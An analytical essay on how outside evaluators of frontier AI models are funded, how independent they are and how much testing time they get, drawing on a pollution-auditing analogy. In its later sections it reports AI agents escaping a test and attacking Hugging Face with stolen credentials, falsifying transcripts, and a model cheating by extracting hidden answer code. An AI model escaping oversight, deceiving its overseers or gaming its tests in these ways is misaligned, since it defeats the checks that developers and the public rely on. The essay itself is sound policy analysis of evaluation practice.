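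Back-checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, whereas a plant's pollution can change between visits. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests on that copy to check whether the first ran them properly and reported the results honestly. This would catch invented or selectively reported results like those in Gujarat.

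It would not show whether the tests were good enough. Standard equipment can measure the actual concentration of soot in a chimney, but there is often no equivalent measurement for a dangerous capability. If a second team finds a capability that the first did not, the first team missed something, but if neither finds it, the model may still have it. Paying for accuracy has the same problem, because Gujarat's formula needs a trustworthy reading to compare with the auditor's. Without one, the bonus would reward evaluators for agreeing with each other, even when they make the same mistake.

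One way around this is to create cases where the answer is already known. Duflo and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economist Rahman for monitoring the monitor, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. In Gujarat, this would have meant asking plants to pollute more, which the researchers thought might be impractical. The AI equivalent is the 2023 proposal to send evaluators models with planted flaws. This would measure how often each evaluator detects flaws, but only the kinds someone thought to plant.

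## Who evaluates frontier models and who pays

The outside groups that test frontier models include nonprofits, companies and government bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for more thorough audits of the leading developers, describes a few private specialists, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Only a few developers take part in this testing, all voluntarily. The table adds Transluce, Vals AI and Faculty, three evaluators that drew attention in 2026.

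| Evaluator | Organisation and money | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit; donations | What AI agents can do on their own, and whether developers could lose control of them |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Model behaviour, and gaps in developers' own tests |
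| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological risks |
| Irregular | Venture-backed company | Cybersecurity |
| Vals AI | Venture-backed company | Performance on tasks from particular industries |
| Faculty | Part of the consulting firm Accenture; Anthropic pays for its work there | Safeguards, and whether models act in line with human values |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | British government | Misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control |
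| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | National security risks |

Apollo has changed the most. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that had given it a legal home, to become a public benefit corporation. This kind of company can make a profit but is legally committed to a public purpose. Apollo cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations. It also set up a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision).

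Many other organisations test AI systems. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates them for clients. Some researchers study harms that the groups in the table mostly leave aside. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami et al., 2025) found that tests of general ability are widespread, while assessments of bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices remain uneven.

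### Counting the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' model cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. It is significantly more concentrated than it would be if the money were allocated at random, but this is a weak comparison because nobody expects funders to choose at random.

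The paper calls its mapping preliminary, and the mapping can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. System cards add another bias because developers write them, so the count misses any test a developer left out. A simple count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as months of expert work. Concentrated funding does not show that any funder influenced a result.

The 68% figure may complicate the idea of evaluator shopping. A developer that dislikes a demanding outside evaluator may not need to find a lenient one, because it can use its own staff instead. Outside evaluators then face pressure to be convenient even when they have no close rival.

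### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR has published more about its funding than most evaluators. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022 as part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors based at TED. RAND, an American research institute, announced about $38 million for Project Canary, its joint programme with METR to develop tests for dangerous abilities (RAND, 2024). METR's share was about $17 million (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

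In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, from METR's latest tax filing. The two figures measure different things, because donors may pay commitments over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get an annual income of $142 million, which assumes that donors will keep promising money at the same rate.

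METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the new commitments come to more than $1.4 million for each of them. Money may no longer be its main constraint. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruitment because AI companies were offering ever higher pay. By autumn 2026 she was telling reporters that METR could not hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

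METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It took no payment for investigating the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Why donate?* adds that METR cannot take donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This is stricter than the rule in Barnes's earlier appeal, which allowed gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

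METR accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. It calls the amount of tokens significant and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the suppliers. METR also takes public money. UK AISI is a donor, and the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, pays METR for technical assistance.

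With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy tokens for any model on the market, but not access to models that developers have not released. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed the process. It gives the example of a "silent exit option", apparently a way for a company to drop out without public notice.

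This is better evidence than the anonymous remarks about fear of losing access in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, because METR is describing its own conduct. It shows that dependence on access shaped the terms of an assessment even though METR charged no fee, but not that METR softened a conclusion.

### Who controls the test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for this kind of dependence called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, funding and models the test needs. Access covers the terms of use, such as time limits and renewal. Adequacy concerns whether the test is technically good enough and suits the place where people will use the system. An evaluator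 is independent if it can choose its targets, run its tests, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

The researchers applied the framework to 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa between November 2022 and December 2025. In four of them, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design. African teams led the design of five others but did not control the infrastructure needed to run or sustain tests. In the remaining three, African teams led the design and had at least partial control of the infrastructure.

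Only two projects, Sunbird AI's speech recognition work in Uganda and a South African language project called SAfriSenti, reached high independence. Both controlled their own design and infrastructure. This did not require a large budget, as one of Sunbird's studies used only about 20 hours of processor time. Where African teams controlled only the design, their independence was at most partial. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions contribute to this result, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. With only 12 projects, they treat it as a documented pattern and not as statistical evidence.

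Researchers examined whether poverty alone explains why some countries play a smaller role in testing AI models. They looked at three joint tests that government AI safety institutes from ten members of an international network ran in 2024 and 2025. In every test, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but no record shows it running a model in any of the three. Nor does any record show Canada, a rich country, running one, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. It is unclear from the records whether either country wanted a larger role.

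The division of labour may have affected quality. In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could have spotted errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring system, and no Indian institute belonged to the network.

The study does not examine commercial evaluators or METR. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count free credits from a provider as only partly under its control. By these rules, METR would get full marks for its donations and lower marks for its tokens and its access to unreleased models. However, the grant rule covers only the current grant, and an evaluator that wants another one still has to consider how the donor will view its work.

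### Four sources of money

Fees from developers can grow with the industry and cover the real cost of a test, but they make evaluators financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, a weakness that Gujarat's plants exploited. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that after an unfavourable report an auditor must ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, fears that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue would begin to rubber-stamp their models. Fathom promotes government-licensed evaluators, so he has an interest in making this argument, but Anthropic largely agrees with him. When it announced that it would pay Accenture directly, it said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. A firm as large as Accenture could survive losing one evaluation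 contract, but a large firm may also have other business with a developer to protect, as Arthur Andersen had with Enron.

Philanthropic funding lets evaluators work without charging a fee, and it has paid for useful work. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, gave $500,000 to a team at FAR.AI, a research group. The team had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. According to Founders Pledge, Google responded to the finding by building its own manipulation tests and cutting the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

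The weakness of philanthropic funding is that a nonprofit can depend heavily on a few donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows how unevenly donors can support a nonprofit that runs benchmarks and studies trends in AI. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million for general support in October 2026 alone. Such a donor can have influence without interfering, because the nonprofit's staff know it might not renew its grant. Donors' interests can also determine which dangers receive attention, which may help explain the uneven coverage that Reuel and colleagues found.

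Some tests also cost more than small grants can cover. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that a realistic test of hacking ability would require his team to buy zero-days, which are software flaws not yet made public. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Founders Pledge's $200,000 grant to Apart Research, for six months of work on manipulation, would buy two to four. When the evaluator raised the problem with a frontier AI company, it suggested that the model could search the open internet for flaws. This is only one man's account, but it describes a developer proposing a cheaper, less realistic test.

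Venture capital lets an evaluator hire before it has enough customers. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will eventually want a return, so it will still need paying customers. Businesses choosing between models will want accurate results, but if most of the customers are model developers, Vals AI will have a conflict of interest because it evaluates their models, and its investors will add pressure to grow.

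A company that sells both evaluations and safety products faces a further conflict. Apollo's warnings about AI agents could increase demand for its monitoring software, which would give it an incentive to overstate risks. If a developer it evaluates also bought the software, Apollo would have a reason to understate them. Leicht wanted evaluators to become commercial and give up any stake in policy. Apollo has done only the first, since its *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a governance team working on policy responses to loss of control.

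Publicly funded evaluators also don't depend on fees from developers, but a government's priorities can change after an election. Dave and colleagues note that American policy required developers to report on their models until 2025. President Trump has since praised AI executives for "self-policing". Governments may also give a public body more duties than its staff can perform. According to Founders Pledge, the European AI Office has a mandate to enforce standards on manipulation but lacks the capacity, so private nonprofits funded by donors have stepped in to help.

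*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggests that different tests may need different arrangements. Governments can develop evaluations themselves, work with contractors or give grants to third parties, or companies can develop their own. The paper proposes nine criteria for choosing among these four options. Choosing test by test makes more sense than looking for a single source of money free of conflicts of interest. Governments are suited to developing tests that need classified knowledge of weapons, for example, but not tests of accounting skill.

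### Donors, careers and effective altruism

In 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, published an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The letter said companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". On 28 November 2026, Bak-Coleman asked in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* whether the Forum's own members met that condition.

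Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up organisations calling themselves independent evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. His main example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum, and was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at the philanthropic fund Longview. He also points out that a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce.

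Much of this money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on the dangers of AI. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same pattern in the oil industry, with a group called "Cleaner Futures" evaluating BP and Shell. He thinks few people would trust its reports, even if the oil money reached its staff through a charity. He applies the test in METR's own conflict of interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning all the details.

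Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs. He replies that structure matters more than intentions, and that evaluators must be independent and the public must see them as independent. That is a reasonable standard for people who want to act as inspectors. But the essay does not identify a report that a donor or former employer changed, and its diagram of connections gives little idea of how strong each one is. Bak-Coleman says the diagram is incomplete and may contain errors, and that he used AI extensively to make it. He also exempts a few Forum members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, from his description.

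A cruder version of the argument had already spread in September. In an X post that drew nearly five million views, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic shares held by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped fund METR through Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures. Protos reported the claim without checking it. According to Forbes, Moskovitz and his wife had moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

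Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that his organisation had not received the shares. These replies answer the charge of personal enrichment, but a weaker concern remains, because a foundation that owns part of Anthropic has more to give away when Anthropic does well. METR does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its donors, though its list ends with "many others".

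Political critics focused on effective altruism itself. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) called it a "cultish movement" and cited Barnes's links to it as a student, along with METR staff who had come from Oxford. It also noted that Paul Christiano, who led the organisation METR grew out of, had once worked and shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. None of this concerns the content of a METR report. Curi describes a more specific complaint, that one of the lead outside investigators in the Hugging Face investigation is married to Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson answered that he joined after the investigation had ended. Curi adds that some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies.

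The scarcity of expertise explains these connections and is again the usual defence of them, but it doesn't make them harmless. Koivula and Tlaie, who advocate a new funding system, point out that a developer's former employees may still hold its shares because they often cannot sell them for some time. An evaluator can deal with that by keeping those people off the relevant assessment, which is the purpose of the conflict rules in the Forum's own standard, AEF-1.

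The two complaints also imply opposite errors. An evaluator loyal to Anthropic would find too little wrong with its models, whereas one convinced that AI threatens humanity would find too much. A critic who makes both complaints can therefore attribute any result to bias. Comparing METR's past findings with later evidence would be a better test of bias.

### A common fund for assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an end to direct payment by developers. Each leading company would instead pay into an AI Assessment Fund in proportion to its investment, for instance 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion each. Philanthropists could also contribute to the fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association,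 would bring the first members together and provide the initial money.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set qualifications for assessors, such as good security and a record of finding flaws, and approve a set of testing methods. The fund would then select and pay an assessor. Companies would have to give assessors enough access, perhaps through secure test environments that protect trade secrets. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. An assessor that worked with only one company would have to stop assessing it after a fixed period.

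The plan resembles Gujarat's central pool. It would remove the most direct form of evaluator shopping, because the developer would no longer award the contract. The fee would also stop affecting the developer's choice, though it was the smallest item in the worked example. Suppose the fund assigns the rigorous evaluator to the developer in that example, which would bear $200 million of the harm from a missed flaw. Even without the fee, the test would have an expected cost of $24 million to the developer, mostly from delay. If the developer hired the lenient evaluator on its own, the total would be $19.8 million. It would therefore save $4.2 million by ignoring the fund, even if it had already paid a nonrefundable contribution.

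So the fund would end shopping for evaluators only if a developer could not replace the fund's assessment with one of its own. A law could require the fund's assessment before release, or insurers could refuse to accept any other. Koivula and Tlaie also see a need for outside pressure, and suggest lower insurance premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments and liability laws that make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires independent assessment in some situations. A minimum testing period would also help, as it did in the worked example.

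A developer that stayed in the fund could still press for looser qualifications or easier methods through the industry's advisory role, or give its assigned assessor less time and poorer access. The contribution formula also has a gap, because a company that rents its computing power from a cloud provider may record much of the cost as operating expenses and so pay less than a rival that builds its own data centres.

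The fund would also have difficulty judging quality. If it could not tell a rigorous assessor from a careless one, it might choose the cheaper, and assessors would compete on price for the fund's business as they once did for the developer's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a somewhat different administrator, one that pays evaluators when they reach agreed milestones and never sees their findings. It therefore could not reward either leniency or accuracy. The paper would also let the administrator commission a second evaluation from a separate panel, which could serve some of the purpose of Gujarat's back-checks if the panel reported errors to someone with the power to act on them.

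Finally, the shortage of interchangeable evaluators would limit the fund, and rotation would be impossible where only one group can test for a particular danger. METR would also have to decide whether money from a developer-funded pool counts as money from developers. Steady funding should attract new groups over time, but METR's trouble finding researchers suggests that the number of groups would grow more slowly than the fund's income.

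## Shorter testing time before model releases

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave its staff and outside groups to test its models from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but days with o3, a more capable model released five days after the article. One current tester called the new schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

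They also complained about which tests OpenAI ran and which model versions were tested, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it further for misuse, such as making biological weapons. This takes specially prepared data and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. Testers also worked on checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test these instead of the version that customers get.

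OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no agreed standard required the extra training. In The Decoder's account, OpenAI did not dispute that the testing schedule had become shorter.

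If the anonymous sources are right, the pressure to shorten testing came from competition among developers. The sources describe a developer setting the schedule and testers objecting to it, which is different from evaluators offering quicker tests to win work.

### How long outside evaluators had

The newspaper's account can be compared with some dates in public documents. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these dates from system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong. The table combines the list's entries for METR and Apollo Research with details from the evaluators' own findings.

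| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | What the evaluator received | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 6 and 12 days | Both models before release | Could not confidently put a ceiling on their abilities |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint | Results apply to that checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Both models before release | Simple agent software only; more effort would probably raise scores |
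| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | The model, its reasoning, and answers to a checklist | Relied partly on OpenAI's answers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo | Less than a week | The model before release | Low deception rates might reflect awareness of being tested |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | The model, its reasoning, and OpenAI's assurances | Did not verify the assurances |
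| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | Gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given in its report | Final model, a version without safeguards, and raw reasoning | No robust measurement |

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from a week or two in late 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR considered an incremental improvement. These figures do not show a steady decline. METR had at least 15 days with o3, the model at the centre of the newspaper's report, which does not contradict the report because other testers may have had less.

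The clearest drop in testing time was between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its release, while outside testers started on GPT-4o about two and a half months before its release. But neither figure measures how long any one tester had access, and informal probing by many experts is hard to compare with a single group's evaluation.

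Evaluators had less time with Anthropic's models. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice". It had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, or about six working days because the period began on a Thursday, and about half as long with Opus 4.6, at three working days. CAISI had about a week with each Opus model, so the drop may reflect UK AISI's circumstances.

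The table includes only tests whose length someone disclosed, and developers may be more willing to disclose long testing periods than short ones. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of this kind. METR first received GPT-5 20 business days before its release, but METR's evaluation took only three weeks. No other testing period in the table comes as close to 20 business days.

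Some models also got no such test. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no model evaluation reports between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, although Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in that period. METR spent part of those months on its Frontier Risk Report, so the gap may reflect a choice about how to use its staff.

### How lack of time lowers rigour

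Evaluators need time to draw out a model's best performance. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The horizon was about two hours and 40 minutes with METR's own agent software, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex software. An evaluator with time to try only Codex would therefore have greatly underestimated the model. METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

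Reading the model's transcripts (records of what it did and, sometimes, its reasoning) also takes time. METR's staff reviewed many failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Dropping them raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR did not think this changed its conclusion, but it would have missed the faulty tasks if it had only counted passes and failures.

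Evaluators also need to check successful attempts, because models cheat. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs or broke the rules more often than any other public model it had tested on its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR did not blame a short deadline for these problems, but an evaluator in a hurry could easily have missed some of the cheating and published a single figure without saying how uncertain it was.

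Developers may also keep changing a model while outside evaluators test it. Apollo received a second checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 two days after the first. An evaluator in that position can start again or finish testing a version that nobody will use. A longer testing period would leave time to repeat the tests on the final model, but only if the developer stopped changing it.

Apollo's decision not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 is the clearest sign that time affected a result. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments. Declining was better than giving a poorly supported assurance of safety, and readers of the card could see that there was no formal assessment. Anthropic still released the model on 5 February 2026, 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint.

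### An example of detection over time

Suppose a model contains a serious flaw, and each week of testing has a 20% chance of exposing it if earlier weeks have not. The chance of missing it after *n* weeks is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance of finding it within that time is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Weeks of testing | Chance of finding an existing flaw | Chance that a model with a clean result has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
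| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 49% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 83% | 1.8% |

The last column assumes, as in the earlier worked example, that one model in ten has such a flaw. A clean result after one week barely lowers that estimate, while a clean result after eight weeks is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't have the flaw.

The same figures, combined with the costs from the earlier example, can show when a developer would want to stop testing. Each extra week costs the developer $2 million, and finding a flaw saves it a net $150 million ($200 million less $50 million). The second week adds 16 percentage points to the chance of detection, worth $2.4 million on average (0.1 × 0.16 × $150 million), which is more than the week costs. The third adds 12.8 points, worth only $1.92 million, so the developer would stop after two weeks. If the decision accounted for the full $1 billion of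 harm, testing would be worth continuing for 11 weeks. A developer can therefore get a weak test even from a careful evaluator by ending the work early.

Real detection rates would not stay at 20% a week. Evaluators may spend the first week setting up, so one week of access would find nothing and three weeks would find 36% of flaws. Later weeks may add little if the remaining flaws need a method the evaluator lacks. However, Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities surfaced only two months into testing.

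### Six days at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to attack software through specified flaws. Many of the agents found a way to communicate. OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. Their investigation followed an incident and was not a pre-release test, but it shows in unusual detail what outsiders can learn in a few days.

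According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the original plan allowed investigators two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited the investigators back for two days starting on 5 August and another two starting on 15 August. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The first set probably overrepresented agents involved in the intrusion, so the larger set was more representative.

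The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had published after two days, they might have misunderstood who was directing whom.

Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Working eight hours a day for six days, they would have had less than seven minutes for each one. They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved.

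METR calls the AI analysts "often-unreliable". They wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators found no sign that the analysts were lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

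The investigators still found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. ExploitGym estimates that this fault affects 30–40% of the targets. To check how complete the evidence was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript behind each. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small trials.

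The broad findings are more reliable than the individual anecdotes, because the investigators could check the counts against the raw messages but sometimes had to rely on an AI summary of an agent's reasoning. The agreed scope also excluded important questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. More days on site would not have answered these questions without a broader agreement.

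OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. METR said it had marked every important removal. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting investigators had affected judgments it made in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for claiming credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

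### Three levels of access

Evaluators need access to a model and information about it, as well as time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers these needs together. It proposes three levels of access and relates them to different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Possible use |
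|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and see answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training | Safeguards, instructions to the model, and an outline of its training | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also train the model further and see how likely it thinks each word is | Also the developer's test methods and technical settings | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
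| AL3 | White-box: also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Exceptional gains, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. They accept that outsiders might leak trade secrets or learn how to get around safeguards, and that supervising them takes staff time. Their remedies include confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation. For the deepest access, evaluators could work on site or through a controlled connection that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

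Deeper access to a model can make up for some lost testing time. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only ask it questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer, but one who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of it directly. However, the evaluator must know which answer to look for to do this calculation, and deeper access often takes longer to use. Charnock and colleagues also point out that extra documents help little if evaluators have no time to read them.

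They expect a window of three weeks or less to reveal mostly obvious problems, because evaluators can reuse existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or rerun those that fail. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 fits this. But their recommendations come from public reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not compare similar teams testing the same model for different lengths of time, so they have no measured figure to replace the 20% in the invented example. They also assume that the number of testers stays the same, though doubling the team might partly make up for a shorter window if the evaluator could find enough people.

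By that standard, most of the evaluations in the table of testing times would be too short for even AL1. Some did better in other respects. For example, METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to a version of the model without safeguards, both of which help evaluators tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it.

### Have tests become more efficient?

Some of the lost time may not matter. Evaluators can reuse tasks they built for earlier models. METR has developed Hawk, a platform for running evaluations on a large scale, and METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that the intended users include at least one government unit. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge whether the model was deliberately underperforming and found many cases of cheating. In the invented example, software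 that did eight weeks' work in one week would make up for the seven lost weeks.

OpenAI has also spread some testing over a staged release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, at the US government's request, before making it widely available. OpenAI later said the models had gone through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", combining human testers with large-scale automated tests. The company's description of its own work covers the whole process, not the time outsiders had to test the models.

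Automation helps most with tests that already exist. It could not supply the new experiments that Apollo needed, and it does not address the complaint that OpenAI had never run its extra-training test on newer models. Tests are also getting longer. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt at a task, the most it had allowed until then, and some ExploitGym agents ran for several days. When one attempt takes days, a week leaves little time to correct a mistake and try again, even with good software.

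Some evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they had much less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often shared one connection to a model, with a usage limit, so they could not run large tests before the release even if their own software could handle them. These accounts come from people who would benefit from better access, and Axios does not say how many it spoke to. Faster testing software would not remove the bottleneck they describe. METR found it very helpful when OpenAI raised the limit tenfold during the Hugging Face investigation.

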